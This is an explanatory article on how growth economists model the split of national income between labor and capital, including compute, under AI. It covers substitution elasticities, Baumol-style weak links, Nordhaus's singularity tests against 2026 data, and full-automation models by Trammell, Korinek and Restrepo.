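# Who Receives the Income from AI: Growth Economists on Capital, Compute and Bottlenecks

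## How economists work out which input receives the income

National income is everything a country's people and firms earn in a year from producing goods and services. Part of it pays for work, and the rest goes to the owners of machines, buildings, software, land and other assets. Growth economists, who study why economies get richer over decades, have begun to ask how artificial intelligence would change this division. If AI makes the economy much richer, the extra income could go to workers, as long as they still do things that AI can't. It could also go to the owners of the chips and data centers that run AI, or to whoever owns something that stays scarce while everything else gets cheap.

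The labor share is the fraction of income paid for work, and the capital share is the fraction paid to the owners of assets. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) defines the labor share as the percentage of output that accrues to workers. Workers can earn more than before even if their share falls, as long as total income grows enough.

### The Kaldor facts

In 1957 the economist Nicholas Kaldor observed that in industrial economies, output per person grows at a roughly constant rate over the long run and labor's share of income stays roughly constant. In their survey of the models, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) treat these "Kaldor facts" as the baseline from which sufficiently advanced AI would depart.

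The growth fact has held up well in the United States. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Charles Jones (2025) showed that American income per person has risen by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Electricity, the transistor and the internet all arrived in that time, but none moved the economy far from the trend.

The evidence for a stable labor share is weaker. The share stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, according to a speech by the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr that EconoTimes reported in *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). It had reached its lowest level on record by the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics page *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026). Today's AI can't have started a decline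 that began in 2001. In the September 2025 revision of their survey, Trammell and Korinek judged that any rise in the capital share was modest and that other forces could easily explain it. Their judgment predates the latest figure, but the timing of the decline still supports it.

### Production as a list of tasks

Most models in this literature describe production as a set of tasks. A hospital, for example, has to read scans, move patients, order supplies and send bills, and either people or machines can do each of these tasks. In these models, automation means that a task moves from labor to capital.

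For each task, firms use a machine or a worker, whichever is cheaper. In Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), a firm compares how much of a task it gets done for a dollar of machine rental with how much it gets done for a dollar of wages. A machine can therefore take over a task that people do better, if the machine is cheap enough. Rising wages can also lead firms to automate without any new invention.

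Joseph Zeira built the simplest model of this kind in 1998. In it, every task receives a fixed fraction of total spending. If machines do 40 of 100 equally important tasks, their owners receive 40 percent of income, and if machines take over ten more, the owners receive 50 percent. The model therefore predicts that automation raises the capital share. Jones (2025), in the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, points out that the share stayed roughly the same during the twentieth century despite a great deal of automation. Later models drop the fixed fractions and let spending on a task depend on how scarce its output is.

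### The elasticity of substitution

How strongly spending responds to scarcity depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input or task replaces another. If one input becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another and buyers respond by using 2 percent more of it relative to the other, the elasticity is 2.

When an input becomes 1 percent more plentiful, its relative price has to fall by 1 percent divided by the elasticity of substitution before buyers will take the extra supply. With an elasticity of 0.5, the price falls by 2 percent, more than the quantity rose, so the input's share of income shrinks. With an elasticity of 2, the price falls by 0.5 percent and the share grows. Economists call inputs complements when the elasticity is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. An earlier and longer version of Trammell and Korinek's survey, *Economic growth under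 transformative AI* (2020), gives an example of each. Food is a poor substitute for other goods, so people spent a larger part of their income on it when it was scarce. Factory goods are a good substitute for handmade ones, so people spent a larger part of their income on them as they became plentiful.

The standard way to put this into an equation is the production function with constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

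$$Y = \left[a K^{\rho} + (1-a) L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\varepsilon - 1}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $Y$ is output, $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity and $a$ is a weight between 0 and 1. $K$ is effective capital, meaning machines counted by what they can do, so a chip twice as fast counts as two chips. $L$ is effective labor, counted in the same way. When the elasticity is exactly 1, the function becomes $Y = K^{a}L^{1-a}$, which economists call Cobb-Douglas. Capital's share of income is then fixed at $a$ and labor's at $1-a$, whatever the quantities of capital and labor.

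To get from output to income, the models assume that each input earns its marginal product, the extra output that one more unit of it makes possible. The justification is competition: if a firm paid a worker or a machine's owner less than that, a rival firm could profitably offer more. Multiplying each input's marginal product by its quantity gives the ratio of the capital share to the labor share:

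$$\frac{s_K}{s_L} = \frac{a}{1-a}\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{\rho}$$

Whether capital's share of income rises or falls as effective capital grows relative to labor depends on the sign of $\rho$, which is negative when the elasticity is below 1 and positive when it is above. In an economy with a capital share of 40 percent, capital earns two-thirds as much as labor. Suppose effective capital quadruples while labor stays the same. At an elasticity of 0.5, $\rho$ is −1, so the ratio of capital income to labor income falls by a factor of four to one-sixth, and the capital share falls to about 14 percent. At an elasticity of 2, $\rho$ is 0.5, so the ratio doubles to four-thirds, and the capital share rises to about 57 percent.

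| Elasticity | Capital share afterwards | Output | Wage | Total income of capital | Income per unit of effective capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% | × 1.43 | × 2.04 | × 0.51 | × 0.13 |
| 1 | 40% | × 1.74 | × 1.74 | × 1.74 | × 0.44 |
| 2 | 57% | × 1.96 | × 1.40 | × 2.80 | × 0.70 |

With the low elasticity, the owners of capital have four times as much of it but together earn about half of what they earned before, so each unit of capacity earns about an eighth of its old income. The example assumes the quadrupling. Investors would pay for that many machines only if the machines had become cheap enough to justify the lower income.

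### Why a smaller share need not mean a lower wage

The wage rises at all three elasticities, including the one at which labor's share drops from 60 to 43 percent. Trammell and Korinek show that this is general for two inputs, as long as doubling both inputs doubles output (constant returns to scale) and each extra machine adds no more than the one before. Under constant returns, payments to the two inputs exactly use up output:

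$$K F_K + L F_L = Y$$

where $F_K$ and $F_L$ are the marginal products of capital and labor. Differentiating with respect to $K$ and rearranging gives

$$F_{LK} = -\frac{K}{L} F_{KK} \ge 0$$

The term on the left is the effect of more capital on the wage. Since $F_{KK}$ is zero or negative, that effect can't be negative. In the limiting case of perfect substitutes, it is zero, so adding machines doesn't change the worker's productivity.

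The proof covers more capital, or better capital, when the production function has two inputs and doesn't change. Wages can fall if either condition fails. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy with one sector run entirely by robots and another in which people work with equipment. When robots improve, investors move capital out of equipment and into robots until both earn the same return, which leaves each worker with less equipment. Wages then rise only if the technology that makes workers productive improves fast enough to make up for the loss. If equipment earns a third of the income in the sector that employs people, and robots get 10 percent better each year, that technology has to improve by more than 5 percent a year.

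*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models AI capital and labor as producing tasks together, with ordinary physical capital as a separate third input. More AI lowers the labor share when the elasticity of substitution between AI and labor exceeds 1, but it lowers the wage only when that elasticity exceeds about 3. Between those values, workers' income rises even as their share of total income falls. AI and workers share a given stock of ordinary capital, so more AI leaves less of it for each worker. This outweighs the help AI gives workers only when AI is a very close substitute for them.

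### What the estimates show

In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Havranek, Gechert and colleagues collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity between capital and labor from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, but it fell to 0.3 after they corrected for publication bias and for two choices of method that push the estimates up. Jones and Tonetti cite newer work with values between 0.4 and 0.7. They add that these figures are an upper bound on the elasticity between tasks, because firms can also respond to cheap capital by automating more tasks.

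With an elasticity of 0.3, the quadrupling in the example would leave capital with less than 3 percent of income. Machines have multiplied, but capital's share has not fallen like that. The usual explanation is that the formula depends on capital relative to *effective* labor, which grows as technology raises what each worker can produce. That technology has improved by about 2 percent a year since the Industrial Revolution, so effective labor has roughly kept pace with capital and the shares have stayed about the same.

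All of these estimates describe past machines. Trammell and Korinek's central question is whether AI will raise the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor above 1, making capital a close enough substitute for labor to drive growth on its own. Historical data can establish where the economy starts, but they can't settle whether AI will have that effect.

### Three kinds of return to compute

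These models treat compute, the chips and data centers that run AI, as capital that factories can keep producing. In ordinary talk, "the returns to compute" can mean three different incomes, and an example helps separate them. Suppose a server costs $100,000 and loses $25,000 of its value each year, and investors could earn 8 percent elsewhere. A rent of $33,000 a year is then just enough to make the server worth buying. The $8,000 left after subtracting the lost value is the ordinary return on the chips.

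Suppose demand for AI jumps and the rent rises to $60,000 because new chip factories take years to build. The additional $27,000 is a scarcity rent, meaning income above what is needed to get the servers supplied. It attracts investment in new chips, and the added supply brings the rent back down to $33,000, unless another input, such as electricity, limits how many servers can run.

Or suppose a single company controls the chip's design and keeps production low so that the rent stays at $60,000. The same $27,000 is now profit from market power. The company has no reason to build the capacity that would erase it, so the profit lasts until rivals or regulators intervene.

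Most of these models leave out market power. Models of innovation often give inventors a temporary monopoly, but mainly to explain why firms pay for research. Jones and Tonetti explicitly assume perfect competition, and with constant returns the payments to capital and labor use up all of output, so no profit remains. A prediction that compute will earn a small share of income is therefore compatible with a few AI companies becoming very profitable. The statistics don't isolate monopoly profits either. When the labor share is 52.8 percent, the other 47.2 percent combines them with ordinary returns and scarcity rents.

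### Whether the growth is worth the risk

*The A.I. Dilemma*, which Charles Jones circulated in 2023 and published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024, examines how much danger people should accept to get the extra income from AI. In its simplest model, AI raises growth to 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of human extinction for each year of use. The answer depends heavily on how fast the value of extra consumption declines as people get richer. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, the best choice is to run the AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and brings a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the value declines somewhat faster, the acceptable risk drops to between 2 and 4 percent. It rises back to between 25 and 30 percent in a second model, where AI also halves death rates, because longer lives don't lose their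 value the way extra purchases do. The paper has no production function and no split between labor and capital, so it can't show which input earns the income. Its only remark on inequality is that poorer people would accept more risk than rich people because they have more to gain from higher consumption.

### The two main answers

Growth economists give two main answers to how income is divided. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones developed the first, in which income goes to the people who do the essential tasks that machines still can't do, because whatever machines produce in abundance becomes cheap. Trammell and Korinek set out the second, in which machines become able to do every task at an affordable cost and nearly all income goes to the owners of capital, including compute.

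## The case that income goes to the tasks machines cannot do

### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast-growing productivity, such as farming and manufacturing, tend to shrink as a share of GDP, while industries where productivity grows slowly, including many services, take up a larger share. A haircut takes a barber about as long today as it did in 1967, but a factory worker now produces far more in an hour. Barbers' pay has to roughly keep up with factory pay, or nobody would become a barber, so haircuts get more expensive relative to factory goods. People keep buying haircuts because factory goods can't replace them, so haircuts take a growing share of spending, and the higher prices become income for barbers. Economists call this effect Baumol's cost disease.

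### Automation against falling prices

Aghion, Jones and Jones built Baumol's observation into a task model, in a chapter that they circulated in 2017 and published in 2019. Machines do a fraction $\beta$ of all tasks and people do the rest. The tasks are complements, so $\rho$, the exponent from the CES function, is negative. With capital and labor spread evenly over their tasks, the ratio of the capital share to the labor share is

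$$\frac{s_K}{s_L} = \left(\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\right)^{1-\rho}\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{\rho}$$

Automation raises $\beta$, which increases capital's share of income. Accumulating machines raises $K/L$ and lowers the price of what they make, which reduces that share. If machines go from doing half of all tasks to two-thirds, and the elasticity is 0.5, the ratio of capital's share to labor's quadruples. If capital per worker also quadruples, the ratio falls by a factor of four, and the shares return to where they started. Zeira's model includes only the first effect, which is why its prediction failed.

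The chapter also considers a case in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. The capital share starts at zero, rises and levels off at about one-third. People eventually do almost none of the tasks but still receive about two-thirds of income. Tasks that are already automated keep losing value, so the capital share stays at one-third only because machines constantly take over new ones.

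This outcome depends on the pace of automation, which the model assumes. If automation ran faster than prices fell, the capital share would climb. Aghion, Jones and Jones wrote that economists didn't know enough to say which assumption is right. They also described a rival explanation by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in which people invent new tasks for workers as quickly as machines take over the old ones. Both explanations fit a century of stable shares, but workers depend on new kinds of work appearing in Acemoglu and Restrepo's explanation, while in the model they only need some of the old work to stay hard for machines.

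### Measuring past automation

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure both sides of this race in American data. In the March 2026 version of their paper, which they call preliminary, they treat machines and people as perfect substitutes within any single task, but the tasks themselves as strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3.

Firms switch to a machine as soon as it costs no more than the worker, so the switch itself adds nothing to output. But it moves the payment for that task from the worker to the machine's owner. The gain in output comes later, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have. Because tasks are complements, those improvements also shrink the share of income that the owner receives for the task.

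To estimate how much faster machines improve than people, Jones and Tonetti start from official statistics for private business between 1950 and 2023. Total factor productivity (TFP), meaning output per unit of all inputs combined, grew by 1.2 percent a year. The part of productivity that acts like an increase in the amount of labor grew by 2.3 percent a year. Automation contributes to this growth because workers with fewer tasks left can put more time into each. On their measure, 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks moved to machines each year, and the resulting concentration of labor added 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.4 percentage points, to annual growth. That leaves roughly −0.1 points a year for people getting better at a given task and all other sources of productivity combined.

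Nearly all the growth in TFP must then have come from better machines. Only about 35 percent of income went to machines over the period, so to have this effect they must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. The gap is at least 3 points in every sector Jones and Tonetti examined, and 9.5 points in the computer industry. The calculation assumes that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labor costs. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines.

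They also calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. At least 87 percent of TFP growth would have disappeared. The capital share would have fallen to almost zero, when in fact it reached 42 percent.

No statistical agency records which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate this. They used its Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks for each sector that people could do in principle and that already existed in 1950. They then used ChatGPT to estimate how far machines had taken over each task at intervals of about a decade. By these estimates, the average automated share of tasks in private business rose from one-third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. In the January 2026 version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti called this measure the key "weak link" in their results.

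The results depend heavily on the automation rate. If the true rate is half of ChatGPT's estimate, the gap between machines and people in private business drops from 3.6 points to 0.1. The elasticity matters less, but still a good deal. The gap is 2.2 points at an elasticity of 0.1 and 6.2 points at 0.5. A small gap wouldn't refute Aghion, Jones and Jones, because in their model prices fall as machines accumulate, even if the machines never improve. But it would undercut the claim that rapidly improving machines have driven most past growth, and the simulations that Jones and Tonetti build on that claim.

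### What infinitely productive machines would add

Suppose AI became infinitely good at some of the economy's tasks and nothing else changed. Let $X$ be the output of those tasks, $N$ the output of all the others and $\sigma$ the elasticity between tasks:

$$Y^{\rho} = bX^{\rho} + cN^{\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma} < 0$$

The weights $b$ and $c$ are constants. Under competition, the tasks in $X$ receive the share $s = bX^{\rho}/Y^{\rho}$ of income, and the others receive $1-s = cN^{\rho}/Y^{\rho}$. As $X$ grows without limit, $X^{\rho}$ shrinks to zero, because the exponent is negative. New output $Y'$ then satisfies $Y'^{\rho} = cN^{\rho}$. Dividing by the old $Y^{\rho}$ gives $(Y'/Y)^{\rho} = 1-s$, and therefore

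$$\frac{Y'}{Y} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

Software accounts for about 2 percent of GDP. With an elasticity of 0.3, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only 0.9 percent. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work earns half of labor's two-thirds share of GDP, so $s$ is one-third. They report that infinitely productive cognitive work would raise GDP by 18 percent, although the formula gives closer to 19.

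Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, contains a larger example, which the journal's managing editor describes in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). In the example, AI replaces all cognitive labor, assumed to be 50 percent of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19 percent. The formula gives that result at an elasticity of 0.2. At 0.3, the gain would be 35 percent.

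| Elasticity between tasks | Software (2% of income) | Cognitive work (one-third) | Half of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% | 700% |

Small differences in the elasticity therefore turn a modest gain into an enormous one, and at an elasticity of 1 the gain is infinite.

The division of income changes even more than its total. As $X$ grows without limit, the income share of the automated tasks falls to zero, so the owners of the machines earn nothing from them and all income goes to the remaining tasks. Workers as a group can still lose. In the one-third example, cognitive workers, other workers and the owners of existing capital each start with a third of income. After automation, the cognitive workers earn nothing and the other two groups split an economy that is 19 percent larger, so each gets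 about 60 percent of the old GDP. Workers in the remaining jobs earn 78 percent more than before, but labor's total income falls from 67 to 60 percent of the old GDP. These figures are for the case where the cognitive workers stay idle. If they moved into the remaining jobs, output would rise further, but the competition would push wages there down.

### Three futures for the capital share

Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy that automates gradually. New ideas improve machines, and better machines help produce more ideas, so automation accelerates. The long-run capital share depends on how well machines can eventually do the hardest tasks.

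| The hardest tasks | Long-run capital share | Long-run growth if AI continues past patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Machines eventually do all of them | 100% | Explosive |
| Machines get ever closer to doing all of them | About 36% | Rises very slowly toward 19% a year |
| People always do the last 3% | 0% | Falls toward 0.5% a year |

If people keep 3 percent of the tasks forever, the owners of the machines that do the other 97 percent eventually receive almost none of the income. Machine output becomes so plentiful that an extra unit is worth almost nothing, and growth slows to the rate at which people get better at the tasks they still do.

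The middle figure of 36 percent comes from an assumption about how steeply machines' productivity falls as tasks get harder. Jones and Tonetti chose the steepness to make the model reproduce the capital shares of 1950, 1975, 2000 and 2023. We should therefore expect the simulated share to stay near its historical level. The result shows that a stable share is possible under near-complete automation, but it's weak evidence that one is likely. They acknowledge that the historical data don't show what happens to the last few tasks.

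If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth follows nearly the same path in all three futures for the next 75 years. It reaches only about 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be without the acceleration. Economists could therefore learn little from decades of ordinary growth about whether capital will eventually receive all income or none.

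In another version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 percent a year, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones's May 2026 slides, which share his article's title, contain newer simulations in which growth reaches 13 percent by 2040. The possible long-run outcomes for the capital share are the same, but they occur within decades.

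Critics doubt that even this version captures AI. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that each new idea in the model improves machines by the same proportion at every task, whereas real companies would aim their research at the tasks that hold production back. The model also has no separate category for AI research, so AI can't specifically speed up its own improvement. Coey suggests adding digital workers that firms can accumulate, and letting machines make people more productive at the tasks they still do.

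Most of these changes would shorten the period in which scarce human work earns a premium. Machines that help people with the hardest tasks could have a different effect, since workers would keep those tasks while producing more. Coey concedes that "it takes a model to beat a model" and hasn't built one, so there is no estimate of how much sooner the premium would disappear. The objections are still a good reason not to read the 75 years as a forecast. Jones gives a similar warning in his article, calling his perspective "inherently speculative" (quoted in Kling 2026, *AI Links, 8/21/2026*).

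### The computer share of income

By Jones's count, a desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. If computing were a good substitute for everything else, its share of income should have risen sharply. Jones and Tonetti find that the share of private business income paid to information technology rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. The price of computing fell faster than firms increased their use of it, as one would expect with an elasticity of substitution below 1.

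The series comes from a 2024 release by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so it largely misses the boom in AI data centers. Other evidence suggests the share may now be rising. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* reports that the five largest cloud companies invested about $380 billion in 2025, with estimates of $755 billion for 2026 and $1.09 trillion for 2027. Investment isn't income, but it buys equipment that has to earn income. If all $755 billion went into American servers that earned the 33 percent annual rent from the earlier example, they would bring in about $250 billion a year, a little under 1 percent of US GDP. A few years of such spending could push the computer share past its dot-com peak.

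A rise in the computer share during the build-out would be little evidence against the weak-links account, because the share also rose in the late 1990s before falling for two decades. Prices are dropping quickly again. Taylor (2026), in *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online*, reproduces a summary of work by Mert Demirer, Andrey Fradkin and Nadav Tadelis, who find that the price of AI has fallen roughly a thousandfold. Total spending on AI grows only if buyers increase their use by more than that. A continued rise in the computer share after chip supply had caught up with demand would be real evidence against the account.

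### When the bottleneck is not a person

As the computer share of income fell after 2000, owners of other kinds of capital gained, not workers. In Jones and Tonetti's own figures, the total capital share rose from 33 percent in 2000 to 42 percent in 2023. The low elasticity implies that whatever is scarce earns more, but the scarce thing need not be labor.

In slides from February 2026, Jones calls talented people "the scarce input." He uses radiology as an example of how this scarcity helps workers. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them and they earn more. Software can read scans, but radiologists also do other work, which becomes more valuable when scan reading gets cheaper. Jones expects Uber drivers to fare worse, because a self-driving car takes over the whole job.

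But the same February slides illustrate weak links with the rubber seal that failed on the space shuttle *Challenger*, the supply chains that broke down during the pandemic and the ASML machines that factories need to make advanced chips. When a machine is the bottleneck, the extra income goes to the company that makes or owns it, and workers share that income only if the company also needs scarce workers.

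Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) makes this the main objection to Jones and Tonetti, whose later version uses an elasticity of 0.2. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical human at general work by around 2030. After that, most of the weak links still limiting growth would be things like energy. The low elasticity would then no longer protect wages, and the income could go to the owners of power plants or land. Even if some tasks could be done only by people, workers would receive this income only if production depended on those tasks. Restrepo captures this condition by separating bottleneck work from supplementary work.

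## The case that full automation sends income to capital and compute

Scarce human work supports wages only while machines can't do some essential task. If machines become able to do all of them, income in the same kind of model goes to capital instead. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, capital ends up with 100 percent of income. Several economists have worked out how this would happen and how it would affect wages.

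### Nordhaus's model of a singularity

Nordhaus (2017), a Yale economist, asked in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* whether better computers could make economic growth accelerate without limit, which he calls a singularity. He circulated a first version of the paper in 2015, and a journal published the final version in 2021.

His model has two inputs, labor and "information capital". Machines get better every year, and people invest a constant fraction of output in building more of them. Output then grows at the rate

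$$g_Y = s_K\,(g_A + g_K) + (1-s_K)\,g_L$$

where $g_K$ and $g_L$ are the growth rates of machines and labor, $g_A$ is the yearly improvement in each machine and $s_K$ is the capital share. If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, the capital share rises as effective capital outgrows labor, so the fast-growing input counts for more and more. Faster growth also pays for more machines, which raises $g_K$. With an elasticity below 1, the capital share falls toward zero instead, and growth in output per person dies out.

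Nordhaus simulated the first case with an elasticity of 1.25, a fixed number of workers and machines that improve by 10 percent a year. The economy looks fairly ordinary for decades. Growth passes 20 percent a year at about the time the capital share passes 80 percent, and after about 70 years growth is too high to fit on his chart. By year 80, wages are growing by 200 percent a year. Wages rise even as labor's share heads to zero because machines are still an imperfect substitute for people, so the enormous stock of machines makes each worker more productive.

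### His six tests

If the economy were on this path, some statistics should already be moving in the predicted direction. Nordhaus checked six of them, using American data that mostly ended between 2012 and 2015.

| What the model predicts | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labor above 1 | Close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Accelerating productivity | Growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Failed |
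| Rising capital share | Up by almost half a point a year since 2000 | Passed |
| Capital growing ever faster than output | Ratio of capital to output falling slowly since 1960 | Failed |
| Information capital a rising part of all capital | Rising, mostly because of intellectual property | Passed |
| Unmeasured computing gains showing up as productivity in other industries | No broad sign of it | Failed |

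He extrapolated the trends in the two tests that passed. The capital share would reach 80 percent around 2100, give or take 20 years, and information capital would take more than a century to dominate the capital stock. He concluded that "the Singularity is not near."

Nordhaus also looked at consumer spending in 89 categories since 1929. Categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, as Baumol's cost disease predicts. The effect slowed total growth by only about 0.1 percent a year.

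### The tests on the latest data

The labor share has kept falling. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) series, it dropped another 0.7 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, from 52.8 percent to about 52.4 percent. It was 63.9 percent in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *a new low for american workers*. The share going to all other income has therefore risen by about 0.43 points a year since then, close to the 0.47 points in Nordhaus's projection. At that pace, it still wouldn't reach 80 percent until around 2100. But labor lost about 0.9 points in the latest year, and if that continued, the share going to all other income would reach 80 percent in the 2060s.

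Workers' share of income also fell by a broader measure. Pay and benefits dropped to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

The capital-share test still passes, but it doesn't identify the cause of the rise. Labor's share has fallen 11.5 points since 2000, and about 8 of those points were lost by 2017, well before today's AI. GDN Online attributes the long decline to weaker unions and to factories moving abroad, with automation and possibly AI as more recent causes. Nordhaus wrote that economists didn't understand the rise in capital's share well enough to link it to computing. Capital's measured share also includes depreciation and the income of business owners, so he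 considered the measured increase an upper bound.

Productivity is weaker evidence. Output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026). But quarterly figures are volatile, and the increase over the full year was 2.1 percent (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*), about as fast as American income per person has grown for 150 years. The yearly figure had been 2.9 percent in the first quarter, according to Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed. It thinks employers have been getting more out of their existing staff while hiring little, which can't go on forever. I would therefore still mark this test as failed.

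Wages don't fit the model well either. In Nordhaus's simulation, workers' share of income falls but their wages rise. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, however, found that hourly compensation, adjusted for consumer prices, fell by 0.1 percent over the four quarters to mid-2026. One year of high inflation could explain that decline.

### Machines that build machines

Trammell and Korinek's simplest case makes machines and people perfect substitutes:

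$$Y = AK + BL$$

Here $A$ is what a unit of capital produces in a year, and $B$ is what a worker produces. Since output can itself be machines, $A$ is also the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Labor's share of income is

$$\frac{BL}{AK+BL}$$

The number of workers is fixed and the number of machines isn't, so this share falls toward zero.

Suppose output is 100, of which workers produce 60 and machines 40. Five machines build one new machine a year, after making up for their own wear, so $A$ is 0.2. People invest 30 percent of output. Output then grows by 0.3 × 0.2, or 6 percent a year. If machines also improve by 5 percent a year, the growth rate rises over time.

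| Year | Output, machines unchanged | Labor share | Output, machines improving | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60% | 100 | 60% |
| 10 | 179 | 34% | 280 | 21% |
| 20 | 321 | 19% | 1,381 | 4% |
| 30 | 574 | 10% | 13,803 | 0.4% |

Workers together earn 60 in every row, so they don't get poorer, but they get none of the growth unless they own machines. The first pair of columns shows that the labor share can collapse without further invention, just because people build more of the same machines.

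The result depends on how much people invest. Trammell and Korinek note that people who live mainly off capital currently save more than people who live off wages, so the shift in income could speed up the process. They also describe an exception in which machines might build more machines without help, while producing consumer goods still requires people. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor in consumer goods is exactly 1, consumption grows quickly and labor's share of it stays constant. At a lower elasticity, human work limits consumption growth, as in the weak-links account. Trammell and Korinek set the constant-share case aside because it requires an elasticity of exactly 1.

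### What happens to wages

Wages stayed flat in the example because machines and workers were interchangeable and workers never became more productive. Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of robots to immigration. If the newcomers have exactly the same skills as existing workers, wages return to their original level once investors have supplied enough equipment for everyone. If their skills differ, both groups gain from trading with each other, and the total wages of the original workers rise, although those in the jobs that the newcomers do best may lose.

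Wages can fall when robots draw capital away from workers' equipment, as in the two-sector economy described earlier. Solving that model gives $Y = AK + \tilde{B}L$ again, but the wage $\tilde{B}$ now depends on how good the robots are:

$$\tilde{B} \propto A^{-\alpha/(1-\alpha)}\,B$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of income that equipment earns in the sector that employs people. If that share is one-third, a doubling of robot productivity cuts wages by 29 percent, unless the technology that workers use improves at the same time.

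Korinek and Donghyun Suh fitted a task model to aggregate data to trace wages through the whole transition to full automation. In their model, wages rise at first, then fall and stagnate at a low level once machines can do everything. Trammell and Korinek consider the initial rise robust, because labor becomes concentrated in fewer tasks. They are less confident in the low final level, because another model that fits the data equally well can give a different one.

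### Rising wages can trigger full automation

Full automation can happen without a sudden breakthrough in AI. Suppose a robot that can replace a worker already exists but costs far too much. In an ordinary growing economy, wages keep rising while the robot's price stays the same, so the robot eventually becomes cheaper than the worker.

In Trammell and Korinek's version, people start building robots once

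$$\frac{K}{L} > \frac{1}{\theta}\cdot\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

where $K/L$ is capital per worker and $1/\theta$ is the price of a robot that does one worker's job. With $\alpha$ at one-third, the threshold is half the price of the robot. If the robot costs \$1 million and each worker has \$250,000 of equipment, capital per worker has to double. At 2 percent growth a year, that takes 35 years.

After that point, additional capital no longer raises wages, because investors can turn it into robots. General technological progress still raises wages, but cheaper robots lower them. With the same $\alpha$, wages fall if robots improve more than three times as fast as total factor productivity.

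This makes the fall in the labor share much harder to avoid. Someone who expects slow progress in AI can reasonably predict that the fall will come decades later, but the argument assumes only that machines able to do all work can be built at some price and that growth continues. Trammell and Korinek conclude that it would be difficult to steer technology so that growth and the labor share both stay above zero forever.

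### Restrepo's price for human work

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) derives what a worker would earn once machines can do every essential task. He assumes that people develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means that a finite amount of compute can do any kind of valuable work, and that the stock of compute keeps growing without limit. He counts the energy and machinery for physical work as part of compute where necessary.

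Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing unless the amount of that work increases or its price rises without limit. His examples include growing food, producing energy, science and national security. He calls work supplementary if its amount can stay fixed and its price still won't rise without limit. He suggests the arts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics as examples.

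He then shows that compute eventually does all bottleneck work. If people alone did one such task, its output would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and its price would climb until it became profitable to use compute instead. This holds even for tasks that people do relatively better than machines. Trading countries specialize in what they do relatively best, but when one is vastly larger, it has to produce both goods because the smaller one can't supply enough.

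If all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

$$Y = A\left(Q + \sum_s c_s H_s\right)$$

where $Q$ is the stock of compute and $H_s$ is the number of people with skill $s$. The term $c_s$ is the compute needed to replicate the most compute-hungry work that such a person can do, and $A$ is the output from one more unit of compute. A worker earns $A\,c_s$, which is the value of the compute that employing the worker saves. If that compute would rent for \$40,000 a year, the wage is \$40,000. People who do supplementary work that nobody has automated earn less than this, since otherwise firms would automate it.

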